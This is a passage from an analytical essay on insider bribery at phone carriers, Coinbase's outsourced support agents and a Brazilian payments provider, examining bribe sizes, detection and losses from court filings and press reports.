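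Fahd made his first known approach in June or July 2012, when he contacted an AT&T worker on Facebook under the name Frank Zhang. He offered the worker significant sums to unlock phones secretly and asked for help recruiting colleagues, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. He paid some early recruits to identify other employees who might take bribes, prosecutors said in the department's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019).

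This arrangement helped Fahd because he was a stranger on another continent using a false name, and he had no good way to judge which workers were short of money or likely to report him, whereas their colleagues did. It also gave him some protection, since if a recruiter misjudged someone, AT&T would learn the recruiter's name before it learned Fahd's.

AT&T alleged in its lawsuit that Marc Sapatin, a call-centre worker, told a colleague that she need only click on a link someone else would send her. He allegedly said a program would then run invisibly on her computer, and she would receive $2,000 every two weeks. That is $52,000 a year, which may well have been more than her salary. According to the lawsuit, Sapatin also told her that "many people across the country" were involved at AT&T and other phone companies.

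Whether or not that was true, telling her so was shrewd, because a worker who believes that many others are already involved will expect a lower chance of being caught. But approaching her was risky for Sapatin. AT&T could describe the conversation in some detail, which suggests that the colleague, or someone she confided in, eventually told the company.

AT&T said in a civil suit that it believed another worker had taken a job at the call centre specifically to join the scheme. If so, this was planting rather than bribery. The claim is plausible because large call centres hire often, and a buyer with friends inside one can tell an applicant exactly what the job offers.

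Fahd told recruits to use prepaid phones and anonymous email accounts, to set up sham companies with business bank accounts, and to write a fictitious invoice for every deposit. Abouammo, by contrast, created his invoice while FBI agents waited downstairs. The AT&T workers received money by bank transfer, by Western Union and in cash. In February 2015 Jiwani flew to Houston to deliver a bribe, and that August another insider flew from Seattle to Dubai to collect one from Fahd.

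Fahd may have pressured the workers with more than money. After his sentencing, the acting US attorney in Seattle, Tessa Gorman, accused him of "intimidation" as well as bribery, according to the Associated Press' *Bothell workers helped Pakistani in $200 million phone fraud*. The published accounts describe no specific threat, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the word.

### From buying unlocks to buying a way in

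At first Fahd paid the workers to unlock phones for him. He sent them lists of IMEIs, the unique numbers that identify phones, and they submitted an unlock request for each one under their own logins. They then told him which requests had succeeded. Fahd could unlock only as many phones as the workers had time to process, and he needed their cooperation for every batch.

In the spring of 2013 AT&T introduced a new system that made it harder for the bribed call-centre workers to unlock phones. Fahd hired a software developer. The workers gave him confidential information about AT&T's computers and procedures, and installed malware to collect more, including other employees' login details. The developer used this information to build a second program that could submit unlock requests automatically on instructions from outside the company. Two of the workers installed the first malware in April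 2013, and each received $11,000 that month.

Under the old method, unlocking another thousand phones meant more work for someone at the call centre, who would expect more money for it. Once the program was running, Fahd could unlock another thousand for almost nothing. In principle, he could pay a single bribe to have the program installed instead of repeatedly bribing staff to unlock phones.

In practice, Fahd kept paying the workers, who had to run the program at work with valid staff logins. The offer of $2,000 every two weeks resembles rent for a computer and a login more than a single purchase, though the rent was cheap. At the scheme's overall average of about 49 cents a phone, $2,000 corresponds to about 4,100 phones, which a program sending requests milliseconds apart could in theory process in minutes.

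The acceptance condition helps explain why this was such a good bargain for Fahd. A worker's threshold for accepting a bribe does not depend directly on how many phones the buyer unlocks, so Fahd could get far more unlocks from each recruit without necessarily paying more, as long as the extra unlocks did not make detection much more likely.

Around 26 September 2013, AT&T's asset protection team noticed a surge in unlock requests, according to the lawsuit described in *AT&T Sues 3 Former Workers for Alleged Mobile Phone Unlocking Scheme* (Weiss, 2015). The unlocking software recorded which employee's login had sent each request, and a disproportionate number came from two workers' logins. Their requests were milliseconds apart, much too fast for a person to have sent them. By October AT&T had found the malware.

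The number of requests exposed the workers at AT&T, whereas the suspicious lookups at Twitter had gone unnoticed for months among legitimate ones. The slower manual scheme had run from summer 2012 to spring 2013, apparently without attracting attention, though AT&T may have introduced the new system because it already suspected abuse.

AT&T's investigators approached several of the workers, who then left the company. The Associated Press reported that AT&T fired two of them. The Record places the departures in April 2013, before Fahd turned to malware, but the indictment places them after the malware was discovered in October. If the indictment is right, Fahd switched from buying unlocks to buying access because of a change to AT&T's software, and he did not need to replace his recruits until the malware was discovered.

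Fahd seems to have taken about a year to replace them. According to the indictment, he began recruiting new insiders in November 2014. On the 12th he told Jiwani to send $4,000 to one person and $1,000 to another. Two Western Union payments of $4,052 and $948, totalling $5,000, followed the next day. Later that month Fahd posted a router from Dubai to the first person, who passed it to the second to connect to AT&T's network. Such devices let Fahd connect to the network from outside the company and again submit requests himself.

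The person who received the router had installed malware for Fahd in April 2013. He may have passed the device on because he no longer worked at AT&T. Prosecutors alleged that both current and former employees helped test the equipment. A corrupt worker who is dismissed loses access but still knows the company's systems and staff, and can act as a go-between for the buyer.

This last stage lasted almost three years, until about September 2017, whereas AT&T had found the malware within about six months. It continued even after September 2015, when AT&T sued three former Bothell workers over the earlier scheme. By then the company knew which building and function Fahd had targeted, and how. The public record does not explain why the last stage went on for so long. Fahd's tools used other employees' logins as well as his recruits', which may have made the requests look less concentrated.

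### What the workers received and what AT&T lost

In the 2018 indictment, prosecutors put the bribes at more than $1 million. By the time of the sentencing in September 2021, the figure was $921,700 paid to three employees, according to Top Class Actions (2021), which cited the legal news service Law360. The Associated Press rounded this to $922,000. Both totals may be right, because the indictment covers everyone who joined the scheme, while the later figure covers only three people.

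Prosecutors first alleged more than 2 million unlocked phones, and AT&T later counted 1,900,033 in a forensic analysis. AT&T calculated its loss as $201,497,430.94. Prosecutors traced at least $5.3 million in revenue to Fahd, using what they described as limited records.

| Measure | If bribes were $921,700 | If bribes were $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe per phone | 49 cents | 53 cents |
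| Damage ratio | 219 | 201 |
| Fahd's traced revenue per dollar of bribes | $5.75 | $5.30 |

The largest known sum for one person is $428,500, which prosecutors alleged in the 2019 press release on Fahd's extradition without naming the recipient. Sapatin is the most likely recipient, since the Associated Press described him as Fahd's main contact at the company. If the money was spread over five years, it came to about $85,700 a year. (The Justice Department's sentencing release calls the scheme "seven-year", but the indictment dates it from April 2012 to September 2017.) The other two workers would then have shared about $493,000. These are large sums for call-centre workers, and the average of 49 cents a phone, taken alone, greatly understates what it took to recruit them.

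In its 2015 lawsuit, AT&T alleged that Sapatin had received $10,500 by October 2013 and that another worker had received at least $20,000, together about a thirtieth of the later total. The later total is higher partly because the scheme continued for four more years. AT&T also lacked the bank records and guilty pleas that prosecutors later obtained. Companies investigating their own staff usually lack such evidence.

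The damage ratio depends even more on the loss estimate. The Stranger's *AT&T Employees in Bothell Allegedly Took $1 Million in Bribes* (August 2019) put AT&T's loss at $5 million. With that figure and the same bribe total, the damage ratio would be about 5 instead of about 200.

The $201 million figure is better supported, since it came from AT&T's forensic work and the judge used it to set restitution. It covers only what customers failed to pay for their phones, so including lost service contracts would make it larger. But some customers who bought an unlock might have stopped paying anyway, and AT&T would have lost that money without Fahd. The loss averages about $106 per unlocked phone, which is plausible for phones that cost several hundred dollars.

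Fahd's known revenue was only about $2.80 a phone. Swift Unlocks charged at least $10, so either the retailers kept most of the money or prosecutors found only part of his income. He spent freely on $1,000-a-night hotels in Dubai and a $30,000 watch, and boasted of paying the singer Jay Sean $100,000 to perform at his wedding. Even so, AT&T lost about $38 for every dollar prosecutors traced to him. A company that judged the likely bribe from its own potential loss would therefore overestimate what a buyer like Fahd could afford.

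When AT&T sued in 2015, it said the scheme had involved no improper access to customer information and had not adversely affected customers. But prosecutors argued at the time of Fahd's sentencing that losses on this scale would have reached consumers through higher prices, as well as hurting shareholders.

### The sentences

American prosecutors indicted Fahd in 2017, and Hong Kong authorities arrested him in February 2018. He arrived in the United States in August 2019 to face 14 counts. Jiwani had died by then, and Boise State Public Radio (2019) reported that three former AT&T employees had pleaded guilty and were cooperating with the government.

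Fahd pleaded guilty in September 2020 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Prosecutors asked for 15 years, and Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced him to 12, noting that he had continued the scheme after learning that law enforcement was investigating him. In a letter to the judge, Fahd apologised and wrote that he had become "obsessed with the money", but prosecutors pointed out that he had not helped them recover any of it.

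The employees received much lighter sentences than Fahd. Sapatin got 18 months in prison, and the two workers with smaller roles got probation. This may be partly because they cooperated. Fahd had kept some distance from the people he recruited by having some of them find others, but Sapatin, his main contact, could still help prosecutors connect him to the scheme.

The courts also ordered the workers to repay money to AT&T. Judge Lasnik ordered Fahd to pay $200,620,698, which is $876,733 less than AT&T's stated loss. The Justice Department attributed the difference to restitution already ordered against bribed employees. The $876,733 is about 95 per cent of the $921,700 the three workers had received, which is close to the full forfeiture assumed in the stricter version of the acceptance condition. But a worker who has spent the money may never repay it, so the expected penalty is probably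 smaller than the amount ordered.

Most of these penalties came years after the workers first agreed to take part. At least one had begun working for Fahd by mid-2012, and Sapatin was sentenced to prison in September 2021. For someone in a poorly paid job, $11,000 paid within days may easily have outweighed a distant and uncertain punishment. The simple form of the acceptance condition leaves out this delay, so it overstates the threshold at which a worker would accept.

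### Stealing a login instead of buying one

A buyer who finds insiders too expensive may be able to get access without paying them. Argishti Khudaverdyan, who had owned a T-Mobile shop in Los Angeles, ran a similar business unlocking phones from T-Mobile, another large American carrier, using login details he stole from employees. The scheme brought in tens of millions of dollars, according to the US tax agency (IRS, 2022). A judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to pay $28,473,535 in restitution.

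The possibility of theft limits how much some insiders can charge for access. If a criminal can trick one employee out of a password for very little money, another employee who wants $100,000 for the same access is unlikely to get it. Insiders can charge more when a password is not enough. Fahd, for example, needed people who could tell him how AT&T's new system worked and, later, people who could walk into the building with a router.

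### SIM swaps and the price of a single act

Some people who bribe phone company staff want access to one customer's account rather than millions of unlocked phones. In a SIM swap, a phone company moves a customer's number to a different SIM, the card or digital profile that identifies a phone to the network. Staff do this legitimately when a customer loses or replaces a phone. When a criminal arranges the swap, the victim's calls and text messages go to the criminal's phone. The messages may include login codes and password-reset links from banks, email services and cryptocurrency exchanges, which the criminal can use to take over the victim's accounts.

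American prosecutors have brought cases against phone company workers who sold SIM swaps. The price that has attracted the most attention, about $300 per swap, comes from unsolicited text messages that T-Mobile and Verizon staff reportedly received in 2024. These offers are weaker evidence than the AT&T figures because they do not show that anyone accepted or that the sender would have paid.

If the offers were genuine, one swap was worth about 600 times Fahd's average bribe per phone, partly because swaps are hard to sell in bulk. Each one targets a chosen victim, whose phone suddenly stops working and who is likely to complain to the carrier within hours. The carrier can then check which employee made the change. AT&T customers who had paid for an illegal unlock, by contrast, had good reason not to complain.

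But $300 is very little compared with what a worker could lose. For the invented support worker with $7,000 to lose and no scruples, it is enough only if the chance of being caught is below about 4.3 per cent (300 divided by 7,000).

An offer of $300 should appeal mainly to workers who think the carrier rarely investigates, or who have little to lose because they are leaving soon. It may also appeal to workers who have sold swaps before, because once they have done enough to be fired, another swap adds less to the expected punishment than the first did, while the payment stays the same.

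## The bribery of Coinbase's outsourced support agents, 2024 to 2025

Criminals bribed Coinbase's support agents in India to copy customers' personal details. Callers then posed as Coinbase and talked customers into sending away their cryptocurrency. The criminals didn't need to break into accounts, whereas those who arrange SIM swaps use the victim's phone number to do so. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, counted 69,461 affected customers and has paid more than $300 million over the theft.

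The evidence is weaker than in the Twitter and AT&T cases. Coinbase and TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed the agents, have each described events in a way that limits their own blame. Most of the detail about the bribes comes from customers' allegations in a class-action complaint against TaskUs. Much of the rest comes from former TaskUs employees who spoke anonymously to reporters.

### What an agent could see

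The agents could open customers' account records because their job was to answer questions about those accounts. In a filing with the SEC, the US securities regulator, Coinbase (2025) listed what the criminals had obtained: names, home addresses, phone numbers and emails; the last four digits of Social Security numbers; partly hidden bank account numbers; images of passports and driving licences; and balances and transaction histories. They also got training material and other internal documents that support agents could open. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, the letter it sent to customers, also lists dates of birth.

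The agents could not see passwords, login codes or private keys (the secret numbers that authorise transfers of cryptocurrency). They also could not move customers' money, so a buyer could not have bribed them to transfer coins. In this respect Coinbase had followed the principle of least privilege.

The records were still valuable because they helped scammers impersonate Coinbase convincingly. A supposed Coinbase employee who knows the customer's address, balance and most recent transfer amount is much harder to dismiss than one who doesn't, since the customer would expect only Coinbase to know all that. The caller typically warns that the account is in danger and that the customer must move the funds somewhere safe.

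Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), a public statement issued on the day of the SEC filing, warned customers about callers who give them a wallet address to send funds to, or a new "seed phrase", a list of words from which software generates a wallet's private keys. If a customer sets up a wallet with the caller's phrase, the caller can empty it. In both versions the customer makes the transfer, so Coinbase can't prevent the theft by protecting its passwords and keys. Coinbase also can't reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a payment.

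The balances also helped the criminals decide whom to call. They obtained the details of customers including Roelof Botha, the managing partner of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Government's *Sequoia Capital Partner's Data Hacked in Coinbase Breach* (2025). A stolen record that combines a balance with a home address puts wealthy customers in physical as well as financial danger. Some reportedly hired bodyguards because they feared kidnapping.

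### The scheme in Indore

TaskUs is based in Texas and runs customer service for technology companies from low-wage countries. It had supplied staff to Coinbase since 2017, including a team at its centre in Indore, India.

Customers first sued TaskUs in May 2025, and their lawyers filed a much more detailed complaint on 16 September. Weiss (2025) described the complaint in the *Fortune* article *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*. The plaintiffs alleged that one agent in Indore agreed in September 2024 to sell customer data to criminals. They said that she photographed account records on her screen, up to 200 a day, and that her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers when TaskUs discovered her.

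The plaintiffs also alleged that she and an accomplice recruited other TaskUs employees between September and January. The plaintiffs called this a "hub-and-spoke conspiracy", with the two organisers as the hub and each separate group of recruits as a spoke. According to Digital Money Box's account of the complaint, *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K* (2025), many recruits did not know about the others, so the thefts could continue if TaskUs caught one of them. Citing a former employee, the plaintiffs claimed that even team leaders and operations managers took part.

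If this is accurate, the organisers put secrecy ahead of reassuring recruits. One of the AT&T recruiters had allegedly told a colleague that many people were already involved, which makes a bribe seem safer to accept. Recruits in Indore who thought they were alone would not have had that reassurance, but they could also have exposed fewer people.

TaskUs denied all this. It said it had found only two employees who stole customer data, and that "a much broader, coordinated criminal campaign" against Coinbase had recruited them and affected other suppliers. It also alleged in September 2025 that some of Coinbase's own employees were involved, but did not elaborate.

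Reporters independently confirmed the central event. Five former TaskUs employees told Reuters that the company had caught a woman in Indore photographing her work computer with her own phone (*Sources Say Coinbase Breach Linked to Customer Data Leak in India*, reprinted in Claims Journal, 2025). They had learned this from company investigators or from colleagues who saw it happen. They said she and a suspected accomplice were accused of passing Coinbase customers' information to hackers for bribes. A person familiar with the matter said the incident happened in January 2025.

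Using a phone camera was sensible because photographing records leaves no evidence on the employer's computers, whereas downloading or emailing thousands of them does. But the agent still has to open each record, and a company can log that. Two hundred photographs in an eight-hour shift is about one every two and a half minutes, and few of those lookups could have matched a real customer's enquiry. Either the allegation exaggerates her pace or nobody was comparing the records she opened with the enquiries she was handling.

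Coinbase said in its SEC filing that its security monitoring had "independently detected" staff opening data without a business need. This is compatible with the story of the woman and her phone, because Coinbase was referring to several incidents, possibly at several suppliers. The statement doesn't show how many records an agent could open before the monitoring raised an alarm.

TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore that January, a company spokesperson told *Fortune*. Digital Money Box put the number at about 300. The plaintiffs, again relying on a former employee, claimed that TaskUs dismissed so many because it could not work out who was guilty. The number of dismissals therefore does not show how many people were bribed. If TaskUs is right that there were two thieves, at least 224 of the people it laid off had stolen nothing.

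### What the agents received

The plaintiffs alleged that the criminals paid $200 per photograph and at least $500,000 in total. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, cited one source with knowledge of industry wages in reporting that TaskUs workers in India earned between $500 and $700 a month. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India's Back Offices Become New Frontline in Global Cyber Threats* reported offers of up to $2,500 per insider.

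| Sum | What it represents | Months of salary |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Alleged payment for one photograph | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| $2,500 | Highest reported offer to one insider | 3.6 to 5 |
| $40,000 | 200 photographs, the alleged daily maximum | 57 to 80 |
| $250,000 | Half the alleged total, if only two agents took bribes | 357 to 500 |
| $500,000 | Alleged minimum total | 714 to 1,000 |

The agents' salaries may have been lower than *Fortune*'s source believed. White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, cited reports that they earned less than $5,000 a year, or under $417 a month. The plaintiffs seem to have assumed a similar figure, because they equated $500,000 with the annual salaries of more than 100 employees. At $500 to $700 a month, that sum would cover only 60 to 83 salaries.

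The alleged figures are also hard to reconcile. At $200 each, $500,000 would pay for 2,500 photographs, yet one agent's phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers. At $200 per customer, she alone would have received more than $2 million. At her alleged maximum pace, she would have earned five to seven years' pay in a day, more than any buyer would have needed to offer.

The gap has several possible explanations. The plaintiffs described $500,000 as a minimum, so the true total could be much higher. One photograph might have shown a list of several customers, or the criminals might have paid only for pictures of accounts that held enough money to be worth a call. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* (2025) gave the rate as $200 per record instead of per picture, which widens the gap. The most likely explanation may be that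 $200 was the price for selected customers. That price is close to the $300 that unknown senders offered phone company staff for a SIM swap, which also targets a chosen victim.

The $2,500 offer is more plausible as a payment to recruit someone. Under the simple acceptance condition, an agent with no scruples who would lose a year's pay ($6,000 to $8,400) if caught would accept it unless they put the chance of detection above 30 to 42 per cent. The prospect of prison would make such an agent more cautious, but agents in Indore had little reason to expect it. By June 2025 Reuters could not establish whether anyone had been arrested. Infosecurity Magazine reported that police had arrested an agent in January, but it also called the plaintiffs' lawyers "prosecutors", and no other account supports the arrest.

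MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also reported that the hackers installed malicious code through weaknesses in Chrome browser extensions. If so, they followed the same pattern as the AT&T buyers, who first paid for individual acts and later used software.

### The buyers and their ransom demand

The people behind the scheme were probably young English speakers. Weiss and Roberts exchanged messages with a person calling himself "puffy party", who claimed to be one of the hackers and attributed the theft to "the Comm", a loose network of teenagers and people in their twenties. He supplied screenshots of emails with Coinbase's security team and of an account belonging to a former Coinbase executive. Coinbase did not deny that they were genuine, and two security researchers who had spoken to him found him credible. He therefore probably had access to the stolen data, but the evidence for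 his account of who did what is weaker, since members of the Comm often seek attention.

He said his group had bribed the agents, collected the data and passed it to other groups that specialised in deceiving customers, in return for a share of the proceeds. An investigator of cryptocurrency crime told *Fortune* that this matched how he had seen the Comm work. A person familiar with the incidents said the callers in recent scams spoke with North American accents.

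The group that bribed the agents received only part of what the callers stole, and the callers must often have failed. A buyer would therefore rationally pay, at most, far less for a victim's record than the typical victim lost.

On 11 May 2025 the group emailed Coinbase, claimed to have customer records and internal documents, and demanded $20 million in Bitcoin for not publishing them. The hackers also offered to sponsor a hair transplant for Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive. The $20 million demand was 40 times the alleged minimum total of the bribes, or about $288 per affected customer.

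Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million demanded and instead offered a reward of the same size for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It expected the theft to cost it $180 million to $400 million, far more than the demand, but paying would not have removed most of that cost. The hacker said his group had already given the records to others, and a promise from him to keep quiet could not have stopped them from calling customers.

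The reward may also have been a better use of the money. A criminal network that divides its work among many people depends on all of them staying silent, and $20 million is probably more than most of them could expect to earn from the scheme. Such an offer makes detection more likely for everyone involved, including the insiders. However, it came after the theft, so it could only deter the next group of buyers.

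### The four months before disclosure

Coinbase publicly disclosed the theft on 15 May 2025, about four months after TaskUs caught the woman with the phone. The two companies agree more about what happened in those months than their statements suggest.

TaskUs said it told Coinbase immediately, and three of the former employees and another person familiar with the matter told Reuters the same. In its filing, Coinbase acknowledged that it had detected cases of improper access "in the previous months" and said it had dismissed those responsible, increased its fraud monitoring and warned customers whose information might have been exposed. It said that only the email of 11 May led it to conclude that these cases were part of a single campaign.

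This distinction matters legally because the SEC requires companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Coinbase met the deadline if it made that decision after the ransom demand, but it was months late if it should have made the decision in January.

Coinbase knew that agents were selling customer details and that customers were falling for callers who posed as the company, so it had good reason to suspect a connection well before May. Its supplier had just dismissed more than 200 people who worked on the Coinbase account. In February ZachXBT, a well-known investigator of cryptocurrency theft, wrote that Coinbase users were losing "tens of millions every month" to scams and that the company had done little about it. Coinbase's version is still somewhat plausible, because criminals impersonate every large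 financial company, and Coinbase could not tell from its supplier's report alone that two agents had photographed records who had bought them or how many other agents were involved.

The earlier warnings to customers seem to have been less complete than the later ones. Coinbase said it notified everyone affected by email at 7.20 am on 15 May. It also said in the letter that law enforcement had not delayed the notice, which rules out one common excuse for a long wait.

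The dates of the theft are also in dispute. Coinbase has traced it to December 2024, three months later than the date in the complaint, and gave the date as 26 December in its notice to Maine's attorney general. Apostol (2025), in *Customer Data Leak in India Could Be the Source of December 2024*, wrote that the intrusion began late that month and lasted several months. White quoted a security researcher who mocked the December date and posted part of a wealthy customer's account record showing dates from 7 to 10 February 2025. If the image is genuine, someone was still copying records after TaskUs had dismissed its Indore team, which would support TaskUs's claim that the criminals had also recruited people elsewhere. An unnamed source also told *Fortune* that the hackers had approached other outsourcing companies and sometimes succeeded.

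The plaintiffs accuse TaskUs of hiding the theft, not just of being slow. They allege that on 10 February it dismissed the human resources staff it had assigned to investigate, as part of "a pattern of concealment". The dismissals would be serious if the allegation is true. The plaintiffs also note that the investment firm Blackstone and TaskUs's founders agreed to buy out the other shareholders, at a valuation of $1.62 billion, less than a week before Coinbase disclosed the theft. This is weak evidence of concealment, because buyers would gain from bad news that lowered the share price. TaskUs called the allegations "entirely without merit".

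Coinbase has pushed for customers' claims against it to go to arbitration, a private process that tends to limit damages and publicity. Weiss suggested that this is partly why the plaintiffs' lawyers sued TaskUs instead. Their complaint was written to show that TaskUs was at fault, so it is not a neutral source on how much Coinbase knew.

### What the theft cost Coinbase

Coinbase's first estimate of $180 million to $400 million covered both reimbursements to customers who had sent money to the criminals and the cost of repairing the damage. Some reports, including one by Digital Money Box, wrongly describe the whole range as stolen customer assets. Coinbase has not published a figure for the thefts alone, so nobody outside the company can say how much the criminals made.

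The actual cost fell near the middle of the range. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lists $307 million in expenses for the theft, about a fifth of the company's operating costs for the quarter. In its annual report, Coinbase (2026) said it had paid $311.2 million during 2025.

Dividing that payment by the alleged $500,000 in bribes gives a damage ratio of about 620, roughly three times the ratio in the AT&T case. The bribes came to about $7 for each affected customer, and Coinbase's costs came to about $4,500. But the $500,000 covers only TaskUs employees, while Coinbase's costs cover the whole campaign, so the true ratio is lower if criminals also bribed agents at other suppliers. If they paid $200 for each of the 69,461 customers, the ratio would be only about 22, but the bribes would total nearly $14 million, and nobody has alleged a sum that large.

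Coinbase chose to bear part of the cost. It described the reimbursements as voluntary and limited them to retail customers who had sent money as a direct result of the theft before 15 May 2025. Without the reimbursements, Coinbase's loss and the damage ratio would have been smaller, and its customers' losses correspondingly larger. The cutoff excludes customers deceived by callers using the same stolen data after that date, by which time Coinbase had warned its customers what to expect.

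### Why outsourced access is cheap

Sergio Garcia, founder of the investigations company Tracelon, told *Fortune* that the support agents had "an economic reason" to accept the bribe. Their low pay did give them a motive, but it was probably not the main reason the scheme worked.

Low wages made the agents in India cheaper to bribe, but the group could have afforded to bribe American agents too. If Coinbase had employed Americans at $3,500 a month, and they had accepted the same multiple of their salary as the reported offer of $2,500 in India, each bribe would have been between $12,500 and $17,500. That would hardly have discouraged a group that thought it could extract $20 million from Coinbase alone.

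The number of people with the same access may matter more. The 226 people dismissed in Indore were one team at one supplier, and a buyer could replace any of them with another, as Montesinos could with most of the politicians he bribed. A buyer who failed in Indore could also try another of Coinbase's suppliers.

Outsourcing also puts a second company between the data's owner and the people who handle the data. Coinbase could monitor which records an agent opened, but TaskUs hired and supervised the agents and was responsible for noticing a phone pointed at a screen. The supplier has a mixed incentive to report what it sees, because an honest report may cost it the contract. TaskUs says it reported the theft immediately. Coinbase had ended the relationship by September 2025.

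The mass dismissal may also have given honest agents elsewhere less reason to refuse bribes. An agent who refuses every bribe normally keeps the job. Agents who expect to be dismissed if a colleague takes a bribe have less to lose by taking one themselves. They also have more reason to report a corrupt colleague early, but only if they believe that an early report would save the rest of the team.

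Another cryptocurrency company, Ledger of France, had a similar breach in 2020. Criminals obtained the details of people who had bought its devices for storing cryptocurrency, and later published contact information for more than 270,000 of them. *Baton v. Ledger SAS* (2024), Midpage's summary of the resulting lawsuit, attributes the leak to TaskUs employees who conspired with an outsider. TaskUs provided customer support for Shopify, the e-commerce company through which Ledger had sold the devices. The summary describes claims at an early stage of the case, when courts don't decide whether the facts are true.

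A leaked contact list identifies people who are likely to own cryptocurrency. An impostor can call Ledger's customers as easily as an exchange's, even though they chose Ledger's devices to keep their private keys away from exchanges and other companies.

### What Coinbase changed, and what has happened since

In its May 2025 statement, Coinbase said it would open a support centre in the United States, strengthen controls and monitoring at all its sites, invest more in detecting insider threats, and run simulated attacks to find weaknesses. Customers whose accounts it had flagged would have to pass extra identity checks for large withdrawals and read warnings about scams. Coinbase also marked the criminals' cryptocurrency addresses so that other companies and the authorities could trace the money.

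The checks on withdrawals are perhaps the most useful of these, because they work even after a bribe has succeeded. If warnings or delays stop half the victims from transferring their money, each stolen record is worth about half as much, and buyers will offer less for it. The American centre should make it easier to supervise agents and prosecute dishonest ones, although by the rough estimate above it would add only $10,000 to $15,000 to the price of each recruit. Coinbase did not mention showing agents less of each record. Few enquiries can require an agent to see a customer's passport, balance and home address at once, and hiding the rest would directly apply the principle of least privilege.

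In May 2025 Coinbase's chief security officer, Philip Martin, said that all the compromised agents worked in India and that the company had dismissed them immediately, according to *Headaches at Coinbase* (Smith, 2025). Police in India arrested a former support agent in December 2025, so the arrest came at least seven months after the agent's dismissal and, as in the AT&T case, long after the bribe.

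In February 2026 Coinbase disclosed a second incident, in which another contractor had improperly accessed the records of about 30 customers. The number may have been small because the new monitoring worked quickly, or because the contractor wanted only a few particular customers, in which case an alarm triggered by unusual volume would have been little help.

The customers' lawsuit against TaskUs is one of a group of cases about the theft in the federal court in Manhattan. A judge there said in September 2025 that TaskUs would be a "major participant", according to Law360's *Estrada v. TaskUs, Inc* (2025). *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (Perera, 2026) reported that a judge dismissed some of the claims in July 2026. The rest of the lawsuit continues, and the allegations about $200 photographs and complicit managers remain unproven.

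American prosecutors have also pursued people who pose as Coinbase. In December 2026 the Justice Department charged Christian Nieves, aged 21, with using fake websites, emails and phone calls to take more than $6 million in cryptocurrency from more than 50 Coinbase users, as reported in EconoTimes' *Justice Department Charges 21-Year-Old Over Alleged $6 Million Crypto-Asset Scheme*. The reported allegations don't connect him to the records that agents sold, and an impostor can find victims without them. But the allegations suggest how much an impostor can make. The alleged losses average about $120,000 a victim, which is 600 times the alleged price of one photograph in Indore.

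## A Brazilian payments technician who sold his login, 2025

João Nazareno Roque was a junior technician in São Paulo at C&M Software, a company that connects smaller Brazilian banks to Pix, the central bank's instant-payment system. He sold a login that thieves used to reach clients' money, whereas Coinbase's support agents could read customers' records but not move their money. Police said Roque received 15,000 reais (about $2,800). In the early hours of 30 June 2025, the buyers took 541 million reais (about $100 million) from one of C&M's clients and more from others.

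Most of what is known about Roque comes from a São Paulo police press conference reported in Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025). *Multi million dollar attack on the Brazilian financial system* (2025), by the Brazilian security firm Apura Cyber Intelligence, compiles the early press coverage and company statements. Both accounts date from the first weeks of the investigation, before any trial.

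### Why a supplier could move the banks' money

Banks hold reserve accounts at the central bank to settle payments with each other. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another through Pix, the paying bank deducts the sum from its customer's balance and sends the central bank a digitally signed order. The central bank moves the sum from the paying bank's reserve account to the receiving bank's, and the receiving bank credits its customer.

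The central bank's system relies on the paying bank to check its own customers. According to Apura Cyber Intelligence, the system does not check whether the payer is genuine or whether the payment looks fraudulent. Anyone who can sign orders in a bank's name can therefore spend that bank's reserves without debiting a customer's account. BMP Money Plus, the main victim, said none of its customers lost money.

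Many smaller institutions connect to the central bank through a provider such as C&M, which served almost 300 of them, and they generally share their signing keys with it. Anchises de Moraes, a specialist at Apura, told Correio Braziliense that a digital bank usually gives only one or two employees, typically executives, access to its reserve account. These employees would presumably have been expensive to bribe, but the thieves did not need them because C&M could also sign orders.

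It is unclear how the thieves got from Roque's login to the banks' keys. C&M said the thieves started with his credentials, but that there were signs they had also used other credentials or authentication tools. Apura's informed guess was that they explored C&M's systems until they found the keys. Roque's login probably could not have moved any money by itself.

### Two payments by courier

Roque was 48 and had come to software late. He described himself online as an electrician with more than 20 years' experience, and he had also installed cable television. The security company Bitdefender quoted a post in which he wrote that many people his age expected to hold executive jobs, while he was eager to start over. He had worked at C&M since 2022. C&M called him an employee, while Correio Braziliense called him an outsourced worker.

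In March 2025 a stranger approached him at a bar near his home. Roque told police that the people who recruited him already knew where he worked. He sold them his login and password for 5,000 reais, and a motorcycle courier brought the cash and collected the credentials. (The Daily Hodl's *$100,000,000 Stolen From Central Bank of Brazil in Single Night* (2025), relaying an Associated Press report, places the recruitment in 2024, but the police gave the March date.)

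In May the group asked him to do more and sent him instructions through Notion, an online note-taking service. He entered commands from his own computer that gave the group remote access to C&M's systems. He received another 10,000 reais for this in 100-real notes, again by courier.

Roque said he had met only the person who recruited him. He dealt with four others by phone and message, without learning their real names, and changed phones every 15 days. As a result, he could tell the police little about the buyers.

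### Five hours on 30 June

The first fraudulent transfer left BMP's reserve account at 2.03 on a Monday morning. BMP provides banking services to other financial companies, so its reserves were large. At 4 am an employee of another bank, CorpX, phoned a BMP executive to say that 18 million reais had arrived from BMP. The executive found other transfers under way and contacted C&M at 5 am, but the transfers continued until 7.04. By then the thieves had made 166 transfers, averaging 3.3 million reais, to the accounts of 29 companies and 79 individuals.

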